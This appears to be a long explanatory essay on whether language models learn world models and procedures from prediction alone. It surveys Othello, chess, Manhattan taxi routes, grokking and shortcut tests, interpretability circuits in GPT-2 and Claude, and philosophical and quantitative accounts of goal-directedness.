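The best reply is that the octopus fails mainly because it has read too little. The islanders had never discussed how to fight off a bear, but the web contains many accounts of bears, sticks and what people have done with them. The relations between words in these accounts reflect many relations between the things they describe, and an octopus that had learned them might give good advice without meeting a bear. Marcus, a critic of GPT-2, also thought it "absurd" to excuse the model because it had only text, since people understand written stories without pictures. That comparison is a little unfair, because people bring a lifetime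 of experience to what they read.

This reply answers only part of the objection. A model that knows how "coconut" relates to every other word may still not connect it to actual coconuts. That gap matters for a theory of meaning, but less for competence, meaning whether a model can learn how a situation works from text alone. Researchers can test this by giving a model the written record of a small world that it never sees.

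### Othello and chess

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a small GPT-type network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "C4". They did not give the network the board or the rules, or tell it that C4 is next to B4.

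After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network using a probe, a small separate program trained to read a particular fact from the network's internal vectors. The best probe was wrong about whether a square was empty, black or white 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong at least 25% of the time. But a probe can find information that the network never uses. They therefore altered the vectors until the probe's output showed one disc as the other colour, and then let the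 network continue. Its predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it evidently used this representation to make its predictions.

Their simplest probes, called linear probes, had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the probes hadn't been trained to detect which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. The network keeps track of this, and a linear probe can read it easily. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features.

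Othello-GPT is good evidence that prediction can produce a world model in conditions that favour one. When every legal move is equally likely, only the state of the board helps to predict the next move. The results were weaker when the network was trained on about 112,000 human championship games. It predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares.

Li and colleagues took the idea from earlier work by Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues, who had trained language models on lists of chess moves. The models nearly always predicted legal moves, which suggested that they were tracking the pieces, but Toshniwal's team didn't look inside them. In 2024, Adam Karvonen looked inside a model trained on real games and found a representation of the board and an estimate of how good the players were. The estimate helps with prediction because weak and strong players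 make different moves. By altering it, Karvonen raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times, so the unaltered model had evidently been able to play better than it did.

### Taxi routes

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a small-scale version of the entropy argument. In a world with a limited number of states and fixed rules, a model that always predicts exactly which tokens can come next has recovered the rules, but one that is nearly always right may have recovered almost none of them. The paper illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

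Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained GPT-2-style models on routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "NE". Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with random variations for traffic, and some from random walks. All the models nearly always chose a legal next turn. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route to a new destination 97% of the time.

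Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated different routes to the same place alike. Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination can take the same turns, however they got there, but the models often treated them differently. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models trained on shortest routes also performed poorly when given detours. Replacing 1% of turns with other legal ones reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the model trained on exact shortest routes.

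Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of models of the same three types and reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model. The last column of the table gives the share of intersections they could identify from the model's vectors at least 90% of the time.

| Training routes | Same-place score, out of 1 (Vafa and colleagues) | Valid routes when half the turns are random detours (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections identified (Beckmann and colleagues) |
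|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with variations | 0.05 | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 97% | 99.6% |

The random-walk model had an accurate map of Manhattan and used it. Beckmann and colleagues could recover most of the streets from the model. When they altered its vectors to move the taxi to a different intersection, the model chose the right next move for the new location in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they put in a random intersection. A separate part of the model represented the direction of the destination. When they removed that part, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

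The model's mistakes came mostly from losing its place on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping form, so a weak signal for the right one can get mixed up with others. This happened most often late in a long ride that was still far from its destination, which was very rare in training. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct location, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the same-place score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still well short of 1.

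A strange map drawn from a model's mistakes is therefore weak evidence that the model has no proper map inside. But the reanalysis doesn't show that the models trained on shortest routes had one. They predicted familiar kinds of routes almost perfectly but represented few intersections clearly. Training data made the same difference in Othello, where Vafa and colleagues found that the network trained on random games did well on their tests and the one trained on championship games did badly. Random play and random walks expose a model to situations that skilled players and efficient drivers avoid, so a rule that works only in common situations is more likely to raise the loss.

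Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough clues to determine the answer. But its same-place score was only 0.21, because it often judged new statements differently after two sets of clues that allowed the same seating arrangements. Solving a puzzle correctly therefore doesn't guarantee a consistent picture of it, even for a model with post-training.

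### Learning the rules of actions

A world model is more useful if it can also predict the results of actions that nobody has tried. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, tested this in five artificial worlds, with tasks such as stacking blocks, ferrying cars and delivering packages. Each action in these worlds has conditions and effects. For instance, a gripper can put block A on block B only if it is holding A and nothing is on top of B. The networks received sequences of actions and information about the state of the world at the start and end, but not in between.

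The researchers then queried each trained network about what was true after every step, worked out the rules from its outputs and gave them to an ordinary planning program. The best network used a form of attention that favours the most recent relevant action. Using its rules, the program produced correct plans for all the test problems in four of the five larger worlds and for at least 93% in the other, a maze. These included plans for starting points and goals that weren't in the training data.

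Networks with standard attention had trouble with long sequences. In the blocks world, they judged every action correctly in only 24% to 36% of sequences up to four times as long as those in training. Yet the rules extracted from their answers on short sequences produced perfect plans in that world. Like the random-walk taxi model, these networks had learned how their world works but couldn't apply that knowledge reliably over long sequences.

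This training was easier than ordinary next-token prediction in one important way: about half the actions in it were impossible, and labels marked which ones. Ordinary text contains mostly what people chose to write and seldom marks what could not have come next. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn usable rules from sequences of actions, but not that it would do so from text alone. A separate program, not the transformer, did the planning.

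### Orbits without gravity

In the experiments on games and streets, the rules of the world determined which tokens were possible. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) chose a case in which a model could predict well without having learned the underlying law. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets until it predicted them very accurately. To test what it had learned, they gave it a small amount of new information and looked at how it extrapolated. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have easily predicted the force on each planet. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law.

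*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that this happened even when a model the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, and that the reason was still unclear. The title suggests an analogy. Johannes Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained them with gravity. Someone who knows a planet's orbit can predict where it will be without knowing why it moves that way.

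This limits what the entropy argument can show, even for a perfect predictor. If Kepler's description predicts all the orbits in the data, a model that learns Newton's explanation instead won't get a lower loss. The difference shows only on questions that the orbit predictions don't answer, such as how strong the force is.

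## How can statistics be told from intelligence?

The contrast between statistics and intelligence is less clear than it sounds, because everything a language model learns comes from statistics. Trained only on lists of moves, the Othello network learned to track a board it had never seen. Both this network and a table of word pairs "only learned statistics", so the phrase describes where an ability came from, but very little about what the model does with a new input.

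A network trained on sums could memorize the answers it has seen, learn to add, or learn something in between, such as a reliable rule for the last digit and a rough guess at the rest. All three would come from the same data, but they differ in how many new sums they get right. Asking which computation a model has learned, and how wide a range of inputs it handles, is therefore more useful than asking whether the model is statistical or intelligent.

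### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that could hold a sensible conversation without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour of typing. When a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and prints the line that follows. After the judge's reply, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Its answers are as good as the programmers could make them, but Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster because it only looks them up.

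If he is right, behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent, because a thinking person and the table could give the same answers. We would also have to know how the system produces its answers. Someone who defines intelligence purely by behaviour can reply that the table is intelligent, but a programmer wrote every clever remark it makes. The example is also relevant to GPT-2's samples, since people wrote the text it learned from.

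Nobody could build the table, though. At an entropy of 1 bit per character, which is within Shannon's range for English, the number of likely texts doubles with every character. For an exchange of only 300 characters, a few short sentences, the table would need about this many entries:

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, too few to store a separate entry for every possible input, so it has to use the same machinery for many different inputs. That machinery could still be a large collection of memorised phrases and rules of thumb, such as the rule GPT-2 used for "who" questions. Experiments are needed to tell such a collection from a general procedure.

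### Cases unlike the training data

The simplest way to test whether a model has only memorized a table of answers is to ask it for one that isn't in the table. Nanda, Chan and colleagues did this with arithmetic in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training.

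The model soon got the training pairs right but did badly on unseen pairs, so at this stage it was in effect a lookup table. After much more training on the same pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network was computing. It had learned to treat each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers meant adding two angles, and going past 112 meant starting another turn of the circle. It did this with a formula from school trigonometry:

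cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers and w is a multiple of 2π/113. The network then gave each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder. It combined several values of w, which made the correct answer stand out from its neighbours. People don't add this way, but the method works for every pair of numbers.

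The network learned from the same data throughout, and it answered the training pairs correctly both when it used a lookup table and when it used a procedure. The description "statistical" was equally true of both stages. The result doesn't show that training usually ends in a procedure, because the researchers penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions over memorised ones, and they found that the change from table to procedure depended on this penalty.

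It is hard to be sure that a test for a general language model is unlike its training data, because the web contains so much. Researchers can avoid this problem by withholding part of an artificial world from training, as with the missing opening in Othello, or by inventing material that nobody would have written. Even then, success on new cases shows only that the model has learned something broader than the examples, which might be the intended procedure or a shortcut that also works on the new cases.

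### Removing the shortcut

A model that relies on a shortcut should fail when the shortcut stops giving right answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen used this principle to build a test called HANS in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). The task was to judge whether one sentence implies a second, and they suspected that models mostly checked whether the second sentence reused words from the first.

This rule would have worked well on MNLI, a widely used training set. When the first sentence contained every word of the second, it implied the second in 2,158 cases and did not in 261. HANS includes many sentence pairs for which the rule fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it.

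The researchers tested four models trained on MNLI, including Google's BERT, which had first learned to fill in missing words. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first. When it didn't, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the models were consistently applying the wrong rule. They did much better after the researchers added similar sentences to their training, so the failure was at least partly due to training data on which the shortcut had worked.

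Altered maths problems provide a similar test. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 school maths problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. The models coped fairly well with new names, but their scores fell more when the numbers changed, even though the steps needed were the same.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Remarks like this lowered the score of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by over 65 percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had extra training in reasoning, lost 17.5 points.

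School problems rarely contain a number that doesn't matter, so using every number is a good shortcut. But a reader might take the remark about small kiwis as a hint to leave them out, so some of the drop may come from misreading the question.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem. The researchers slightly changed each of 279 hard competition problems so that its original method of solution no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the changed problems and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower, though both still solved most of them. Some of the models' mistakes came from using the original method without checking whether it still applied.

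A model can thus learn a real method without reliably using it on the right problems. The exact scores are out of date because developers have replaced all these models with much stronger ones. To find out whether a newer model also depends on familiar problems, researchers would have to alter problems it normally solves.

### A circuit in GPT-2

In both kinds of test, researchers infer the computation from its results. A third option is to examine the computation directly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies a system's parts, what each does, and how they together produce a behaviour. Researchers check what a part does by altering it, as they did with the Othello network.

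In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues did this for the smallest version of GPT-2, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that its accuracy is only about 80%, presumably because the paper counts any word other than the right name as a mistake.

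Each of this model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which can each draw on different positions in the text. To find the important heads, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 on a sentence but replaced one head's output with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names. If GPT-2's preference for "Mary" then fell sharply, that head was important. They started with the heads that directly affected the final prediction and worked backwards to the heads that fed them.

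They found a circuit of 26 heads whose main steps are simple:

1. At the second "John", some heads look back to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. At "to", the last word, other heads pick up this record and use it to steer attention away from "John".
3. A final group of heads at "to" looks back at the names, now mostly at "Mary", and copies the name it finds into the prediction.

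The heads in the final group copy names in general. In a test that simulated full attention to a given name, that name was among the top five words each head would write more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The signal that steers them away from "John" contains the name and its position in the sentence, and the position matters more. GPT-2 therefore uses a kind of pointer to a place in the text, which a store of common phrases would not need.

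The rest of the circuit is messier. Two heads lower the probability of whatever name they attend to, perhaps to limit the penalty when the model is wrong. When the researchers disabled all the main name-copying heads at once, GPT-2's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead.

The researchers measured that preference by subtracting the wrong name's score from the right name's score before the softmax. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. When they replaced the output of every head outside the 26-head circuit with averages, 87% of the difference remained. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. The two usually still behaved alike, but when the researchers searched for exceptions, they found sets of heads for which the results differed by up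 to 3.09. The circuit therefore explains most of the behaviour, but not all of it. Wang and colleagues also left the feed-forward networks largely unexamined, although GPT-2 couldn't do the task when they disabled all those after the first layer.

Knowing the circuit also suggested a way to make GPT-2 fail. If GPT-2 finds the right name by ruling out the one that occurs twice, repeating both names should cause errors. The researchers therefore inserted "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the point where John hands over some milk, so that Mary was also mentioned twice. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

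This procedure works with a wide range of names, places and objects, but it performs a narrower task than the one people see in the sentence. It mainly picks out the name that has occurred only once. Someone who understood the sentence would look for the person receiving the milk, however often she had been mentioned. GPT-2 still got most of the altered sentences right, so it must use other information too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand what happens in those sentences, and that someone could have found the weakness without knowing the circuit.

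### Repeated patterns and later years

Some of the heads in the first step are induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. These heads continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. In GPT-2's unicorn story, for instance, "Pérez" is likely to follow the second "Jorge" because it followed the first.

This takes two heads in different layers. An earlier head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Pérez" carries a note that "Jorge" preceded it. When "Jorge" comes up again, the induction head searches for a position with that note, finds "Pérez" and raises its probability. The combination can be written as a rule in which A and B stand for any two tokens:

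A B … A → B

Wang and colleagues checked that GPT-2's induction heads also do this with repeated sequences of random tokens. Since GPT-2 wouldn't have learned from any web page which random tokens go together, the heads must be applying the rule itself. The rule is very simple and gives a wrong prediction whenever a text doesn't repeat itself, but it doesn't depend on the particular words.

Olsson and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads form within a short period early in training, around the same time that models suddenly get better at using earlier text to predict what follows. In small models without feed-forward networks, there was strong evidence that the heads caused the improvement. In larger models, the evidence was mostly that the two happened together.

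In the circuit for names, induction heads instead help to signal that "John" has occurred before and where. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how they do this. A part that follows one clear rule in isolation can evidently play a different role in another circuit.

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how the same small model compares numbers. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. GPT-2 gave most of the probability to later years. Several attention heads carried the starting year to the end of the sentence, and feed-forward networks in the last four layers then raised the probabilities of the numbers above it. This circuit accounted for about 90% of GPT-2's preference for later years.

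The circuit also worked in some other contexts, such as price ranges, so GPT-2 hadn't only memorised typical lengths of wars. But the circuit could also operate when the comparison should have gone the other way. When a sentence gave 1732 as the year a war ended and left the start year to be filled in, GPT-2 still favoured later years.

### The training process and its product

Alexander drew on research of this kind in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He was responding to people who call language models "just next-token predictors" or "stochastic parrots". The second phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, who used it for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Alexander thinks these descriptions confuse the process that shaped a model with what the model does.

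Alexander compares training a model with evolution. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about having children, and a monk can use his evolved brain to choose celibacy. Similarly, he argues, training favours whatever predicts tokens well, but the resulting computation needn't contain any thoughts about tokens.

Alexander admits that this analogy is slightly off, and that evolution corresponds better to the companies that design AI systems. He thinks next-token prediction is closer to predictive coding, the theory behind his 2019 comparison of GPT-2 with dreams. If the brain learns by predicting sensory input, a child may learn addition partly by predicting what a teacher will say after "three plus three is", and later simply add. He concludes that people are next-token predictors in roughly the sense that language models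 are, and that this doesn't stop either from thinking.

His example was a study of how Claude decides where to end a line of text. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Lines in old emails, legal rulings and computer code often have a maximum width, and a word that doesn't fit goes on the next line. Claude can't see the page. It receives only tokens, which don't come with their lengths.

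In one of the test passages, lines could be up to 50 characters long. The last line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum", which didn't fit, so Claude predicted a line break. In a matching passage the next word was "tin", and Claude predicted the word. Gurnee and colleagues traced how it made this decision:

1. Early attention heads estimate how many characters the line contains so far.
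2. Other heads measure the lengths of the earlier lines, from which Claude estimates the maximum width.
3. A third set of heads compares the two numbers. Each is most sensitive at a different distance from the end of the line, and together they give a good estimate of the space left.
4. Later layers combine this with the length of the likely next word, and raise the probability of a line break if the word is too long.

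Claude represents the character count as a position along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space. In a single dimension, 150 different counts would be hard to tell apart, but it would be wasteful to give each count its own dimension. The heads in the third step rotate this curve to line it up with a similar curve for the line width, so that the heads respond when the count is just short of that width. When the researchers replaced the count with that of another position in a line, Claude's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. When they removed the six dimensions, Claude's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

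The procedure works for a wide range of line widths. Gurnee and colleagues tried widths from 15 to 150 characters, and Claude had adapted to each by the third line. But the character count starts as a rough estimate. The early attention heads multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average length of about four characters, then correct the result if the tokens were longer or shorter than usual.

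The researchers also got Claude to misapply a cue it had learned from code. In records of changes to computer code, the string "@@" can mark a place where it makes sense to start counting. When they inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminum without changing the length of the line, it diverted the heads that normally look back to the previous line break, and Claude no longer predicted a break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they then tried had only a moderate effect, but a few others, mainly ones that occur in code, also disrupted the prediction badly.

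This supports Alexander's main point. Training rewarded Claude for predicting line breaks, and Claude developed a method for measuring lines, so we can't infer from the training task what computation it will produce. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been post-trained, but Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can learn to break lines, so prediction training alone is probably enough to produce this ability.

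The example is weaker evidence for his broader suggestion that a model's insides look like "good, normal thinking". Counting characters is much simpler than understanding a mathematical proof or a person's motives, and a critic could accept the whole line-break study and still doubt that models do those things. His comparison with people also leaves out that a person's brain produces actions, while a base model still produces only predictions after training. "Next-token predictor" accurately describes a base model's job, as his title allows, but it doesn't follow that the model's method is simple.

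### Do people already know how these models work?

Alexander's argument assumes that researchers still have something important to discover inside a model. People often express this idea by saying that nobody understands how neural networks work. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) object that people designed and built the networks, and therefore know their structure, their purpose and the mathematical function that training is meant to approximate. They consider claims of mystery "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst", because they help companies sell AI.

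Guest and colleagues also argue that people can understand a system without being able to predict it. Experts know the physics of a pendulum, for example, but it can still move in ways they can't predict. Each unit in a network does a simple calculation similar to a standard statistical method, and they think that someone who understands one unit understands many of them. In their view, a network is a powerful statistical model that can provide only correlations, and the part people don't understand is the data stored inside it.

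*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes the opposite view, that networks are grown rather than built. Developers choose the architecture and training data, but gradient descent finds the weights, so researchers typically don't know how a network performs a particular task.

The two sides partly mean different things by "understanding". The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explaining a system: the task it performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical or mathematical parts that carry out the algorithm. Guest and colleagues are right that developers know the task and the parts, but developers can know both without knowing the algorithm. In 2019 OpenAI had every weight of GPT-2 and knew exactly how to calculate its output. Wang and colleagues still had to run experiments to discover that the model picks out Mary by excluding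 the name that occurs twice, and that mentioning her again would cause mistakes.

The claim about correlations is also hard to reconcile with the network that learned to add. It learned its method from correlations between inputs and answers, but the method gives correct sums for pairs that were not in its training data. Someone could still call the method a correlation, but then the word would include arithmetic and would no longer describe a limit on what networks can do.

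Guest and colleagues are more convincing when they object to treating mystery as evidence of intelligence. Researchers don't yet know a model's algorithm, but that is no reason to think the model has a mind, or even that the algorithm is clever. It might turn out to be a collection of shortcuts. Claims of intelligence need evidence of what the model does, such as success on new problems or an identified procedure.

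### Traces of the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, who had led the work on HANS, and four colleagues argued that the best way to predict a system's strengths and weaknesses is to look at the problem it was trained to solve. Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from the ones before it. They reasoned that if next-token prediction has shaped a model, the model should do better on tasks that are common on the web and on questions whose answers are likely pieces of text, even when likelihood has no bearing on what is correct.

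One of their tests used a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Moving each letter back by the same number of places decodes any message, whether or not it is a likely sentence. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did much better with a shift of 13 places, which people often use online to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, than with other shifts that are no harder to apply.

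GPT-4 seems to have combined an error-prone way of decoding with a strong bias toward ordinary text. Reliable letter-by-letter decoding would not produce these differences, and guessing from familiar sentences alone would not explain how GPT-4 still decoded some very unlikely messages. Likelihood influenced the answer even where it shouldn't have, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked a real method. People do something similar when they read past a misprint without noticing it.

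This qualifies Alexander's distinction between a process and its product. A model can learn procedures that go well beyond word statistics and still lean towards likely text in its answers. Post-training does not necessarily remove this tendency, since GPT-4 still had it after post-training. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests with o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks, but it was still more accurate when the right answer was likely text. It also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

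## What would count as pursuing a goal?

Having a goal is different from being skilled. A calculator multiplies long numbers faster than any person can, but it has no goal. If someone types in the wrong sum, it calculates what was typed. A weak chess player overlooks threats and gives away pieces, but she is trying to win. When her opponent blocks an attack, she looks for another, and if someone told her that the aim of the game was to lose, she would start playing differently at once. The Othello board, the circuit for names and the line breaks are all evidence about skill. Finding out whether a model has goals requires a different test, and researchers don't fully agree on what it should be.

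### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based on prediction. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagined playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. Tracing the electricity through its circuits would work in principle but take far too long. Following its program was already impractical, because the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to follow. The player's best hope is to work out the most rational move for someone who knows the position and wants to win. Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do whatever serves those desires.

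In 1971 Dennett wrote that ascribing beliefs and desires to a chess computer makes its moves predictable, but doesn't mean that it really has them. In *True Believers* (1981) he went further and argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts such a system as intentional "whatever its innards".

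Dennett's intentional stance may count too many things as pursuing goals. Dennett himself applied it to thermostats, clams and lightning, which an electrician had described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. But saying that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees adds no predictions to saying that it turns the boiler off at 20 degrees. The stance is most useful when no simpler description is practical, as with the chess computer.

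It's hard to find an aim that helps predict a base model's output and clearly belongs to the model. Saying that it wants to predict the next token adds almost nothing to saying that its probabilities resemble those of its training text. Saying that it wants to be helpful leads to wrong predictions, because a base model may continue a question with five more questions. More specific aims, such as Gimli's wish to kill orcs, can predict a particular passage very well, but they seem to belong to a simulated character and not obviously to the model.

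### Habits, outcomes and internal goals

Successful predictions can also come from a system that merely executes a behaviour. Psychologists meet this problem with animals. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may be pressing it to get the food or out of habit, and the two look the same as long as the rat wants the food. To tell them apart, psychologists make the food unappealing, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill beforehand. A rat that was pressing to get the food then presses less, while one acting out of habit carries on.

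The same test applies to the idea that a language model aims at a low loss. During training, a model with that aim and a model that just computes good probabilities would behave alike. They might behave differently when generating their own text, because a model that sought easy predictions could make its task trivial by repeating one word forever. OpenAI's published samples from GPT-2 don't do this. They keep introducing new people and events. This is only weak evidence against such an aim, because even if GPT-2 had it, nothing in training would have taught it to exploit this opportunity.

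A stronger claim is that a model contains an internal representation of a goal, and that this representation causes its choices. A thermostat has a simple version of this. Its dial setting represents a target temperature, and the thermostat switches the boiler on or off by comparing that target with the temperature of the room. We can check that the setting matters by turning the dial. But a thermostat can only control the boiler, so if someone opens a window, it runs the boiler for longer and can't close the window. A chess player with a goal can choose among many possible moves, and can choose a new one when the old one stops working. A network might do this by searching through options for one that meets the goal, which would make it an inner optimiser, but a represented goal could also guide its choices without any search.

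Researchers can support a claim about a system's behaviour just by watching what it does, preferably while disturbing it. To support a claim about its internal goals, they have to find the representation of the goal, change it, and see whether the system then moves towards a different outcome.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, compares two ways of predicting what a system does. One assumes that it is pursuing a particular goal, with more or less success. The other assumes that it acts at random. The better the first does relative to the second, the higher the score:

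MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log p_β(action) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and p_β(action) is the probability that the goal hypothesis gives to the action the system actually took. For a single decision, that probability is a softmax over how well each action serves the goal:

p_β(action) = exp(β × expected utility of the action) / Σ exp(β × expected utility of each option)

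Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The constant β sets how competently the hypothetical agent pursues the goal, from random behaviour at zero to perfect behaviour at infinity. The measure uses the value of β that gives the best predictions. The formula describes the most random way of achieving a given level of success, to avoid assumptions about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success.

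The example in the paper is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is about 0.69, at which the hypothesis also gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese. Its average log probability is then

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

while random guessing between two directions gives ln ½ ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The logarithm is the same one that appears in a language model's loss, so MEG in effect measures how much the assumption of a goal lowers an observer's loss in predicting the system.

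A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 on this measure, because its behaviour is no more likely to be an accident than that of a mouse that always runs towards it. Easy goals give low scores. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, an agent that reliably reached it scored lower for that goal, because more of the other ways it could have behaved would also have reached it. If an agent can reach its target only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the target, so we may not be able to tell from its behaviour alone which of the two is its ultimate goal.

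MacDermott and colleagues also proved that a system's MEG is zero for any goal it can't affect. During next-token training, the text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so the model's MEG for steering later text must be zero. When the model generates text, its outputs do affect what follows, so its MEG could be higher.

However, the measure is of little use for a language model's own text. If any goal is allowed, we can choose "write exactly these words", and any system that always gives that output will get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise measuring the effects of a system's actions on something other than its output. An observer must then guess which effects matter, and a low score may only mean that the guess was wrong. The score also describes behaviour in familiar conditions, where a true goal and a habit that happens to serve it can look the same.

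### How much of its ability a model uses

A mouse that goes the wrong way one time in five might have poor eyesight, or it might not care much about cheese. Its MEG score is 0.19 in either case, so the score doesn't separate poor ability from weak motivation. The weak chess player's blunders would likewise lower her score however badly she wanted to win.

Tom Everitt, who had worked on MEG, tried to separate the two with another group. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

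GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two models must each build the tallest tower they can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. Model A measures blocks accurately and could average 17 cm if it made full use of that ability, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Model B measures badly, and its towers average 16 cm, the most it could achieve.

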